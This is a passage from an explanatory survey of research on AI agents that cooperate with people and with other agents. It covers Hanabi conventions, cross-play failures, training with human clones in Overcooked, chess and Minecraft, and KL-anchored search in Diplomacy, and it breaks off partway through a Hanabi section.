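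The agent averaged 24.17 points in two-player Hanabi, or 23.92 under the rule that a team scores 0 if it loses all its lives. Its conventions reduced uncertainty about the hidden cards by about 40% compared with the hints' literal content and card counting alone. When an agent hinted "red" or "yellow", its partner played its newest card on the next move more than 80% of the time. Players usually know least about their newest card, so a single hint that calls for it is useful. All the best agents Foerster and colleagues studied used two colours in this way. Since the rules treat all five colours alike, a separate training run could easily settle on a different pair.

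Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a simpler solution that keeps ordinary exploration. To see the problem it addresses, suppose an agent picks one of Hanabi's 20 two-player actions at random 10% of the time, and otherwise reserves a certain hint for one hand in 100. When its partner receives that hint, the probability that it holds the hand in question is

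(0.01 × 0.905) / (0.01 × 0.905 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 65%.

Without exploration, the hint would be completely reliable. The Simplified Action Decoder therefore gives partners an extra input during training: the action the agent would have taken if it were not exploring. This action doesn't affect the game, but the partner can learn what it means. After training, the agent stops exploring, and its real action serves as this input.

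The best two-player agent that Hu and Foerster trained averaged 24.08 points. The new input added little to that score. Their best agent without it averaged 23.97, and part of the 0.11-point difference came from also training the agent to predict hidden features of the game. The input seems to matter more in larger teams. With five players, it raised the best score from 21.80 to 23.01.

SPARTA, the search method of Lerer and colleagues, improves an agent's decisions during the game. It starts from a "blueprint", a complete policy that all players know. In the basic version, only one player searches. That player keeps track of every hand it could be holding and rules out those for which its partner, following the blueprint, would have acted differently. For each legal action, it simulates the rest of the game many times from the remaining hands, with everyone following the blueprint, and it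 chooses the action with the highest average score. Lerer and colleagues proved that the search can lower the team's expected score by at most

2TΔ|A| / √N,

where T is the maximum length of the game, Δ the range of possible rewards, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulations per move. Quadrupling the simulations halves this limit.

If both players search, each has to work out what the other would have chosen by searching for every hand the other might have seen. In two-player Hanabi, this can mean nearly 10 million cases. The players agree in advance on a maximum number of cases, and when there are more, one player follows the blueprint until later hints have narrowed them down. With SmartBot as the blueprint, a game took about 2 hours of processor-core time with one player searching and 90 hours with both. Starting from Hu and Foerster's agent, the average score rose from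 24.08 to 24.53 with one player searching and 24.61 with both. The share of perfect games rose from 56% to 76%.

Lerer and colleagues also tested search with larger teams, using both learned agents and a later hat-guessing program by Jeff Wu:

| Strategy | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat-guessing program | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| Hat-guessing, one player searching | 22.78 | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |
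| Best learned agent | 24.08 | 23.99 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| Best learned agent, one player searching | 24.53 | 24.61 | 24.49 | 23.91 |

Hat-guessing does badly with two players because each hint has only one listener, so combining several messages into one gains nothing. With three or more players, it beats the learned agents, which suggests that self-play doesn't reliably find the best code even when agents are free to use one. Hu and Foerster suggest that their method may fall short because it doesn't explicitly explore different conventions.

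The SPARTA results also cast some doubt on how valuable a private convention is in two-player Hanabi. SmartBot, whose hand-written rules include human conventions, averages 22.99 without search and 24.46 when both players search, which is only 0.15 below the best learned pair. However, a searching player departs from SmartBot's rules whenever it finds a better action, so a person might find the searching pair harder to follow than SmartBot.

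Even copies can misunderstand each other if they are wrong about what the others are doing. When two copies of SmartBot both searched, each assuming that the other was following the blueprint, their average score fell to about 14. It recovered to 24.18 when they departed from the blueprint only for a substantial gain, but that was no better than having one player search. A follow-up method, *Learned Belief Search* (2021), replaces the exact list of possible hands with a learned model, which makes search practical in larger games, but it still needs the policies of all the other agents.

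### Self-play agents in teams with people

The best-known evidence that self-play agents can work with people comes from the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled all five heroes with copies of one network. In training, its teammates were always copies of itself, and its opponents were its current version in 80% of games and an older version in the rest. It beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against teams from the public.

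OpenAI also let people play alongside its bots. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, 18,689 players tried this cooperative mode, and well-known figures from the game teamed up with three bots in an exhibition match. One of them, Sheever, was touched that a bot's hero had died trying to help. Testers told OpenAI that they felt supported by their bot teammates and learned from them. According to an earlier World Economic Forum report, *These five algorithms worked together to beat humans at a video game* (2018), the bots kept cooperating when a person replaced one of them.

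This is decent evidence that people can enjoy playing with a self-play agent and that the team can still function, but much weaker evidence of good coordination. Carroll and colleagues also mention the success of mixed teams in Capture the Flag, a team game based on the shooter Quake, and point out that the advantage in both games may come from the AI's individual ability. A bot that fights extremely well helps its team even if it misreads its human partner. Both sides had bots in the exhibition match, so we can't infer much from the result about how much the bots helped. The people may also have done much of the adapting.

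Teammates also have less need for a private code in Dota 2 than in Hanabi, which is mostly about communication. Dota 2 shares what each hero can see with the whole team, so the copies receive nearly identical information and have few hidden facts to signal. A fair test of coordination would pair the same people with agents that have similar individual skill but trained with different partners.

### When the partners are no longer copies

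The case for training on the self-play score alone is strong if every partner uses the same policy, any search procedure is common knowledge, and both conditions will hold while the system is in use. The last requirement is probably the hardest to meet, because developers update their models. If they retrain from scratch, the new version may coordinate poorly with the old one. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained ten Hanabi agents with the Simplified Action Decoder. Agents trained from different random seeds averaged 14.12 points when paired with each other, compared with about 24 when paired with copies of themselves. With another self-play method, the average between runs was 7.70.

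Suppose a developer replaces half of a fleet with a retrained version and the agents then meet in random pairs. About half of the pairs will contain one old agent and one new one. If copies score 24 together and mixed pairs score 14, the fleet's average falls to 19 until the update is complete, even if the new version is slightly better with its own copies. Updating every agent at once avoids the problem, but that isn't always possible with vehicles or robots in use.

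Smaller updates should do less damage. Yu and colleagues measured how often a new partner would choose the same action as the agent's training partner in the same situation. Scores rose almost linearly with this similarity (correlations between 0.87 and 0.91). This suggests that developers should build each version from the last one. Berner and colleagues did so more than 20 times in ten months, using a technique they called "surgery". When they changed the network or the game, they built a new network that matched the old one's choices of action, exactly where possible, and then resumed training. They did this to avoid starting again from scratch, but it also means that each new version begins with the old one's conventions, which further training can still change.

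The assumption that every teammate is a copy of the agent fails in a mixed team. The bridge partnership agent, for example, lost most of its advantage when its partner was WBridge5. Dizdarević and colleagues also warn that rigid conventions can be a safety risk where people cannot adapt to them.

People who supervise agents may also need to understand their conventions, even if they never play with them. David Wu, who wrote a strong Hanabi program by hand, studied games played by the Bayesian Action Decoder for Foerster and colleagues. Wu found most of its hints sensible and explainable in human terms, and thought its conventions were far more efficient early in the game than natural human ones. But some meanings were obscure, such as a discard in one game that implied a particular card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red. Even with access to the agent's beliefs about the cards,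 Wu could not work out the exact rule for what order to play several cards in after a single hint. A supervisor who had to catch mistakes during a game would have far less time than Wu did. A hat-guessing code looks at least as strange to an outsider, but it comes with written rules, and Cox and colleagues believe people could learn the simpler version with a little practice.

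## Training with a model of human play or a conventional bot

A code that people could learn with practice still requires them to adapt to the agent. The alternative is to train the agent as a best response to the way people already play, including their habits, slowness and mistakes. The compatible bridge agent learned this way, with a clone of WBridge5 in place of people.

Carroll and colleagues use a scene from Overcooked to show why it matters for an agent to expect human mistakes. One pot holds a finished soup and another needs an onion. Because of the layout, the best plan is for the human to add the onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but the human is already heading for a dish. An agent that expects perfect play assumes the human will turn round, so it also goes to fetch a dish and nobody adds the onion. With a model of how people play, the agent would add the onion itself.

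A best response can learn to make up for people's mistakes, whereas an agent that imitates people copies those mistakes and seldom scores higher than they do.

### Cloning people and training with the clone

To build a model of human play, Carroll and colleagues recruited people online to play the five Overcooked layouts in pairs. After discarding games that ended early or scored less than one person could have managed alone, they had 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 steps long. They randomly split each layout's games into two sets and trained a clone on each. One clone became the agent's training partner, and the other served as a *human proxy*, which stands in for people in tests.

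Because they had so little data, the researchers gave the clones 64 hand-chosen features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, instead of a full map of the kitchen. The clones still got stuck at times, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so a rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place. Most clones paired with themselves scored about as much as an average person in the first three layouts, but they scored much less in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

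The researchers then froze the first clone and trained the agent with it by reinforcement learning. Starting with a competent clone worked badly in most layouts, because the agent let the clone earn the reward alone and never learned to cook well. They therefore began with pure self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone, the agent trained with the clone from the start.

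### Results with the proxy and with people

Carroll and colleagues compared the best response to the clone with ordinary self-play agents and with agents from population-based training, in which three agents learned by playing with one another. Both of the latter types scored very well when paired with agents of their own type. They struggled to match even a plain clone when paired with the human proxy, and the best response to the clone did considerably better.

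The team also trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy itself. This agent had a perfect model of its test partner, so its lead over the clone-trained agent shows how much the clone's inaccuracy lowered the latter's score. The gold standard agent still scored lower than self-play agents paired with copies of themselves, because even an ideal partner can't fully make up for the proxy's slow and imperfect play.

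Sixty people then each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The type of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). It scored highest in three layouts and about as high as the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

The advantage over self-play is less certain than it appears from the p-value. After inspecting the games, the researchers removed 41 that were incomplete or in which the person was mainly watching the agent or getting in its way. They removed similar numbers from each group, so there is no obvious bias, but when those games are included, the difference falls just short of significance (p = .06).

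The agents' behaviour suggests where the gains came from. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots, so if its human partner filled the other, it stood waiting for soup from its usual pot. The clone-trained agent used whichever pot suited the situation. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually moved as if everyone would circulate in one particular direction for each part of the job, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect soup, but when carrying onions it tended to adapt to the route the human had chosen.

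Carroll and colleagues attribute the weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to poor clones of human play, from which the agent learned to expect a partner quite unlike a real person. They also suggest that the agents' results differed less with people than with the proxy because people adapt to their partners. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same path, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear of it, which the proxy couldn't do. Human adaptation probably helps self-play agents most, since they have more odd habits to adapt to.

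### Human habits or just more variety?

Carroll and colleagues consider another explanation for their results. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it sees a wider range of situations, and any erratic partner might have helped as much. They think this unlikely, partly because planning programs that assumed a perfect partner also did badly with the proxy, even though such programs can handle any situation.

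Later work has made the rival explanation much stronger. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents per layout. They recorded games between all pairs of agents, saved every tenth state, and used these states as starting points for more self-play. Each agent still practised only with its own copies. The average scores between agents from different runs were:

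| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Self-play with varied starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 |

A large part of the failure in the last three layouts therefore came from agents not knowing what to do in unfamiliar situations, and fixing it didn't require human data. Gessler and colleagues also built six layouts in which agents have to communicate, for example because only one of them can see the recipe. Varied starting states were not enough in these layouts. In five of the six, agents averaged 60 points or less when paired with agents from different runs, compared with at least 137 when paired with copies of themselves.

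Training with a partly random partner supports the same conclusion. *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2023) builds the training partner by mixing the agent's own policy with random actions. In Overcooked, this method matched or beat methods that need a population of partners, although its agent also had a separate component for predicting its partner's next action. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that practice with varied, imperfect artificial partners also helps agents work with real people.

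Variety may still not replace human data, even in Overcooked. Gessler and colleagues found no gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Asymmetric Advantages, the layout where the earlier self-play agent waited at the wrong pot for its human partner. A habit that all the agents share won't lower their cross-play scores. A better test would pair the same people with two agents, one trained with a clone and the other with an equally erratic partner that has no human habits. Carroll and colleagues did not include the second kind of agent.

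In the original Overcooked layouts, then, variety could account for much of the clone's benefit. Variety is a poor explanation where partners rely on a shared code, as in bridge. An agent trained with partners who bid at random would not learn that a reply of 2♦ shows hearts.

### Conventional bots as partners

Where a conventional bot exists, the agent can practise with the program it will meet, without the errors of a clone. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, tried this with seven simple rule-based programs for two-player Hanabi. Five play sensibly, including IGGI, which plays a card only when it is certain to fit, and VDB, which accepts a 60% chance. The other two, one random and one deliberately reckless, score zero when paired with copies of themselves.

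The team first trained five Rainbow agents by self-play. These agents scored 18 to 19 points with one another, as their similar strategies would suggest. With the seven bots, they averaged only 3.7 to 4.7. Canaan and colleagues then trained new Rainbow agents with single bots and one agent with all seven. Leaving out the two hopeless bots gives these averages:

| Rainbow agent's training partner | Score with the five sensible bots | Score with its own copies |
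|---|---|---|
| Itself (the run that did best with the bots) | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| IGGI | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| VDB | 11.3 | 1.7 |
| All seven bots | 14.5 | 5.6 |

The five sensible bots average 14.6 when paired with their own copies, so the agent trained with all seven bots was about as good a partner for them as their copies were. It did this even though its network keeps no information from before the last action and so can hardly distinguish one partner from another. But it had trained with all of these bots, and it did badly with the only unfamiliar partner it faced, a copy of itself.

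Canaan and colleagues suggest why agents trained with IGGI, a cautious bot, score so low when paired with copies of themselves. IGGI prefers to hint at playable cards, so its partner learns to treat every hint as a signal to play. IGGI also acts on a hint only when it is certain, so its partner can give misleading hints without being penalized. When two such agents play together, one gives careless hints and the other plays the hinted cards.

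The bot an agent will play with is not always the best one to train with. The agent trained with VDB scored 14.9 points with IGGI, while the agent trained with IGGI scored 11.0. VDB's risk-taking probably led to more varied games. All these agents had fairly little training, so more training might have changed the order.

### When the learner exploits the model

As in bridge, the main weakness of this approach is that the agent can learn to depend on the clone's errors. Suppose that replacing the clone with a real person would change the expected score by at most ε, whatever policy the agent used. The best response to the clone would then score at most 2ε less with that person than the best possible policy would. The gap can reach 2ε because the chosen policy may score up to ε lower with the person than with the clone, while the best policy may score up to ε higher.

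A clone is accurate mainly in situations like those in the recorded games, not under every policy the agent might use. During training, the agent tries many policies that lead to other situations, and it will favour any that happen to draw generous behaviour from the clone.

Carroll and colleagues also replaced reinforcement learning with a planning program. The planner worked well when it had an exact model of the proxy. When it used the clone as its model but played with the proxy, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. The planner was especially brittle because it assumed that its partner never acts at random.

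*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) considers three fixes: a more accurate human model, a population of different human models, and training games that start from situations in recorded human play. The first two are hard to build from a few dozen games.

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, address the shortage of data by starting cloning with a network that can already play. Cloning normally starts with random weights, so the network has to learn even that onions go in pots from human games. People usually play much closer to optimally than to randomly, so Yang and colleagues first trained a network by self-play across a vast range of Overcooked kitchens, then continued training it on human-like games. The network then only had to learn from the scarce data how people fall short of good play.

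One test of the idea used a simulated human fitted partly to real data. The simulated human played one game in each of 40 kitchens, and the clones were trained on half of these games. A clone that started from random weights delivered no soup in the test kitchens. The simulated human spent about 55% of its steps waiting, and the clone's prediction score was good largely because it predicted waiting. Clones that started from the self-play network predicted actions no better overall, but they completed deliveries and scored much closer to the simulated human.

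Better clones generally produced better partners. The best response to the plain clone was a worse partner for the simulated human than an ordinary self-play agent. The best responses to the improved clones did better than both in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes only slightly. Yang and colleagues conclude that without a good human model, a designer may do better in Overcooked by assuming that people play optimally. They add that people in this game differ from self-play agents mostly in speed and not much in strategy, so this advice may not apply to games that depend on conventions.

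### Matching the partner's skill

Chess has far more recorded human play, enough to build separate models for different levels of skill. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used Maia, a family of programs that learned to predict the moves of online players at a given rating. The main partner was Maia 1100, which imitates players at about the 20th percentile. In the "tag team" version of chess, each side has a strong senior and a weak junior, and a coin flip before every move decides which of them plays it, so a brilliant move is worth little if the junior can't follow it up.

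The researchers built three seniors:

- Tree searches ahead using only Maia's own estimates of likely moves and good positions.
- Expector considers every way the next two coin flips could fall, simulates the players' replies, and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning.
- Attuned is a version of the superhuman program Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

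Each played against a team of Leela and an identical junior. The scores below are percentages, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Senior, built for Maia 1100 | Tag team with Maia 1100 | Tag team with Maia 1900 | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 41.5 | 0.5 |
| Expector | 66.5 | 53.0 | 14.0 |
| Attuned | 55.0 | 51.5 | 12.5 |

All three beat Leela's team when playing with the partner they were built for, although Leela easily beats them in ordinary chess. Being weaker than Leela doesn't explain this by itself, because Maia 1100 is also weaker and scored only 7.5% as the senior. Expector's own moves gave away an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances, slightly more than Leela's 1.16, but its junior gave away 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's junior.

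Part of that difference comes from setting traps for the opposing junior, which has no equivalent in a common-payoff game. When Hamade and colleagues limited Expector to trying to help its own junior, its score fell to 57%. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%. The 57% figure is a better guide to how much a good partner model helps cooperation.

The last two columns of tag-team scores also show that seniors did worse when the model had the wrong skill level. With Maia 1900, which imitates much stronger players, Tree lost to Leela's team and the other two won by less or barely at all. The reverse mistake did less harm. Seniors built for Maia 1900 still beat Leela's team when their junior was Maia 1100, both in the tag team and in a second format where the senior names the type of piece and the junior chooses the move. Hamade and colleagues suspect that seniors built for weak players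 take risks to exploit blunders, and that these risks backfire against stronger players who don't blunder. If so, designers who are unsure of their users' skill should perhaps train with a model slightly stronger than they expect those users to be.

Matching a partner's skill level is not enough if the style differs. Expector and Attuned both scored 44% with a weakened version of the chess engine Stockfish that played at Maia 1100's level but in a very different style. Expector did better with models of 23 individual players, although it used only the general Maia model nearest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it won significantly in 18 cases. A general model of human play thus kept some of the benefit with individuals, but Expector scored much higher, 66.5%, when its model was exact. No people took part in any of these games.

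### Assistants trained with simulated users

Recent work applies the same approach to assistants that must also find out what their user wants. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft when only the human can see the plan. They compared eight models of human play, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. After ten minutes, real people working alone had built 80% of a house. Models trained only to build well had finished 99% or more, while the best clone had finished only 41%, probably because its small errors accumulated. A clone that also used search to plan its moves reached 75%, and they chose it as the assistant's training partner.

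The resulting assistant reduced the simulated human's work from 245 building actions to 179. Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. These results support training with a human model over imitation, but the study had no self-play assistant for comparison.

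For chatbots, the training partner is a "user simulator", a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation. Developers usually just instruct a model to play a user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared this kind of simulator with one trained further on real users' messages. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small assistant with each simulator, then asked 283 people to choose between the assistants' replies during writing tasks. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the one trained with the human-based simulator 58% of the time.

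Testing with the role-playing simulator overstated the performance of the assistant trained with it. In that test, this assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 and the other scored 88.7. With the human-based simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. A developer who tested the first assistant only with its training partner would have seen a large improvement over the original assistant, which scored 68.5, but the users in the study saw no improvement.

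Suh and colleagues also tried to make role-playing more realistic by starting from real opening messages and assigning varied personalities, such as an impatient user. On a benchmark of real requests, this raised the assistant's win rate against the original from 55% to 61%, compared with 68% for the human-based simulator. Having a larger, more capable model play the user brought no significant further gain. Enlarging the human-based simulator from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate to 75%, and the larger simulator also predicted what real users write more accurately.

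## Self-play held close to human play

A best response to a fixed model of human play can come to depend on the model's mistakes, while agents trained by ordinary self-play can develop conventions that people don't share. A compromise is to train the agent and its partner together, as in self-play, but penalise them for moving away from recorded human play. The partner can then learn to avoid the fixed model's mistakes, and the penalty discourages new conventions.

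### A few observations of an existing convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, imagine an agent that trains in a simulator and then joins a group with settled habits. The designer has a few records of what members of the group did in particular situations. These are too few to clone a good policy, but they may show which of several conventions the group follows. Ideally, the designer would list every equilibrium of the game and pick the one that fits the records best, but that is impossible in all but small games. Observationally augmented self-play (OSP) instead maximises

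expected reward + λ × Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a. The second term is the usual objective of behaviour cloning, and λ sets its weight.

A few records of a group's play can help because the result of self-play depends on where it starts. Suppose two players take turns switching to the best response to each other. A convention's "basin of attraction" is the set of starting policies that lead them to it. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved a theorem about two-player games in which this process always converges and a player who moves closer to a convention never gives the other a reason to move away from it. In these games, correcting a random starting policy to match the records never shrinks the basin of the group's convention, and there is at least one situation for which adding a record enlarges it.

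The theorem applies when the records only set the starting point. Enforcing them throughout training can create equilibria that the original game didn't have. Suppose five players each choose A or B and score a point for every other player who makes the same choice. If a record forces one player to choose A forever, the other four can settle on B, and none of them would gain by switching. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore suggest gradually reducing λ to zero, although a constant λ of 1 caused no problems in their own experiments.

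In the first experiment, ten agents moved around a grid, gaining 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 runs, self-play produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. With OSP, a newcomer could learn which side nine established agents used from 20 records, two for each agent. Behavioral cloning on the same records did not produce a competent driver.

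In the second experiment, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send a listener one of 20 symbols, so there were at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to name the landmarks. Speakers and listeners from separate runs did badly together. Cloning worked for the speaker, which only had to learn three symbols, but failed badly for the listener, which also had to learn to move. OSP worked for both roles with fairly few records.

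Dialogue agents face a similar problem, known as language drift. An agent first learns a human language from recorded conversations, then practises with a copy of itself and receives a reward when they complete a task. Words can gradually change meaning during this practice because the reward doesn't depend on whether a person would still understand them. The usual remedy, which resembles OSP, is to keep training the agent on human sentences while it learns from the reward.

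In the third experiment, two agents could gather plants for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each, which required reaching it at the same moment. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together, because hunting wastes time while the partner is still bad at it. Given moderate amounts of data from agents that did hunt, agents trained with OSP often learned to hunt too, and they scored more than pairs trained together by self-play. Records of existing play can therefore also help a team escape a poor equilibrium if the observed group has already escaped it.

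Actions are often easier to record without the situations that led to them. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) adds such records to training by using a second network that learns to distinguish the agent's actions from the group's, while the agent learns to fool it. In the language experiment, knowing which three symbols the group uses would reduce the 6,840 possibilities to six, and a few complete records could then settle which symbol means what. Tucker and colleagues report that agents matched the desired convention better with as few as two complete records. They also warn that if the recorded actions are unrepresentative, the method will push the agent towards the wrong convention.

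OSP assumes that the group is playing an equilibrium. This is reasonable for driving on the left, but doubtful for the slow and error-prone players in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study, many of whom could presumably have scored more with the same partner. Self-play would tend to remove such mistakes from the simulated partner, so the agent would expect more skill than people have. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that OSP may not be able to model partners of varied skill from a large collection of many people's games.

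### The penalty for leaving human play

Later methods use a clone as the reference and measure how far the agent has moved from it. Write π_h for the human policy and Q(a) for the expected score after action a. The agent chooses its probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π_h(a)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent's policy from the human one. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate, and KL regularisation takes its name from it. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each π(a) must equal the same constant c at the maximum:

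Q(a) − λ log(π(a) / π_h(a)) − λ = c.

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ π_h(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ).

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time and the second 10%, but the first is worth 1 point and the second is worth 2. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e ≈ 2.45 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the agent chooses the second action with probability 0.23. With λ = 0.2, that probability rises to 0.94. The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.46. An action that people never choose has probability zero no matter how many points it is worth.

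The search in Lockhart and colleagues' bridge experiment used a rule of the same form, but its prior was the agent's current policy, which changed after every round. If the values in the example stayed the same, five rounds with λ = 1 would multiply the odds by e each time and bring the probability to 0.94, the same as one round with λ = 0.2. More rounds would bring it as close to 1 as desired, so small steps slow the movement away from human play but don't limit it. With a fixed human policy as the reference, or "anchor", the probability stays at 0.23 however many rounds there are.

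### Search with a human anchor

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) first tested the idea in chess and Go. Clones of strong players tend to be weaker than the players themselves, probably because the clones don't look ahead. The usual search method, Monte Carlo tree search, already keeps its choices near a starting policy, and one of its settings acts as λ. When the starting policy was a human clone, the search won more games and predicted human moves better than the clone alone. In chess, the version of Maia trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves by itself and 54.3% with search. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The search could win more than 85% of games against the clone while still predicting human moves better than the clone.

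This form of tree search isn't sound for games in which players move at the same time, so Jacob and colleagues developed a method called piKL for such games. They tested it in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support works only if it matches the attacker's order exactly, so allies need to anticipate each other. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

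Diplomacy is only partly cooperative. Players need temporary allies to make progress, but only one can win, and any ally may turn on them. A good result therefore reflects some mixture of coordination, tactics and timely betrayal.

On each turn, piKL samples up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from the clone. It then simulates many rounds of choices for that turn. In each round, every player picks orders with probability roughly proportional to π_h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the average value of those orders against the other players' picks in earlier rounds. A network trained on human games estimates the values. The agent's policy is the average over all rounds. Jacob and colleagues proved that its KL divergence from the anchor eventually falls to at most D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the possible reward, so doubling λ halves the limit.

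The agent played against six copies of the clone at several values of λ. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without an anchor by about 5% in score and about 6% in prediction accuracy. A small penalty improved the score here because it helped the agent predict the other players, which were human-like.

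### Diplomacy with and without human data

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned by self-play with no human data to anchor it. In a two-player, zero-sum version of the game, DORA won 87% of the points over 26 games against top human players, who had been free to practise against it first. In the seven-player game, where an equal share of the points is 14.3%, DORA scored 11.0% among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games. SearchBot scored only 1.1% among six DORAs. Two separately trained DORAs also did badly when each played among six copies of the other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%. The same method was superhuman in the two-player game, but in the seven-player game, where it needed allies, it learned habits that outsiders didn't share.

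One agent started from networks trained on human games and always drew its candidate orders in training games from the human policy. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but 3.2% against six DORAs. It had reached an equilibrium that suited human-like players such as SearchBot much better than DORA.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then combined DORA's self-play with piKL's anchor and replaced the single λ with a range of values. They called the result DiL-piKL. In each simulated round, every player draws a λ at random. A player with a high λ plays much like the clone, while one with a low λ calculates more. The agent uses a low λ when it chooses its real move, because a good partner for people doesn't need to make their mistakes.

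Separating the λ of the simulated players from the agent's own shows how the earlier approaches are related:

| λ of the other players | λ of the agent | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | Ordinary equilibrium search |
| Very high | Very high | The clone |
| Very high | Near zero | Best response to the clone |
| A range of values | Low | DiL-piKL |

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two agents named Diplodocus this way. During training, the simulated players in Diplodocus-Low had a λ of 0.0001 or 0.1, and those in Diplodocus-High had 0.01 or 0.1. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, each game had six people and one anonymous agent. The table shows average scores with standard errors, and ranks from a rating system that adjusts for the strength of the opponents and the starting position. The rating system ranked the 43 people and agents who played at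 least five games.

| Player | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| Best response to the clone | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The tournament is good evidence that the anchored agents do better with people than DORA does. It doesn't establish that they are better than the best human players or than a best response to a clone, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

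In games among programs, the two Diplodocus agents scored 29% and 28%, compared with 18% for the best response and 13% for DORA, with standard errors of about 1%. That gap is much clearer, but Diplodocus may have benefited from playing with similar programs, since five of the eight other programs in the field also used DiL-piKL.

Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked one of the two Diplodocus agents as both the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low very weak, while the other two thought it very strong. The experts said the best-response agent kept offering support to other players, often in ways that made no sense, and one remarked that signalling friendship to everyone is the same as signalling nothing. Perhaps the clone it trained against had responded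 to such offers more generously than people do.

In Diplomacy, at least, longer training can undo the effect of starting from human play. Bakhtin and colleagues trained one agent from human-based networks but without an anchor, and it predicted people's orders less accurately as training went on. Diplodocus-High, which had an anchor, improved its score while its accuracy stayed high. In bridge, by contrast, Lockhart and colleagues had credited a human-like start and soft updates for their partnership agent's compatibility with WBridge5.

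### Hanabi with human partners

Hanabi is a cleaner test of cooperation because the players share one score. Hu and colleagues started from about 240,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. Their clone averaged 19.72 points with its own copies. They then built an agent called piKL3 in three steps:

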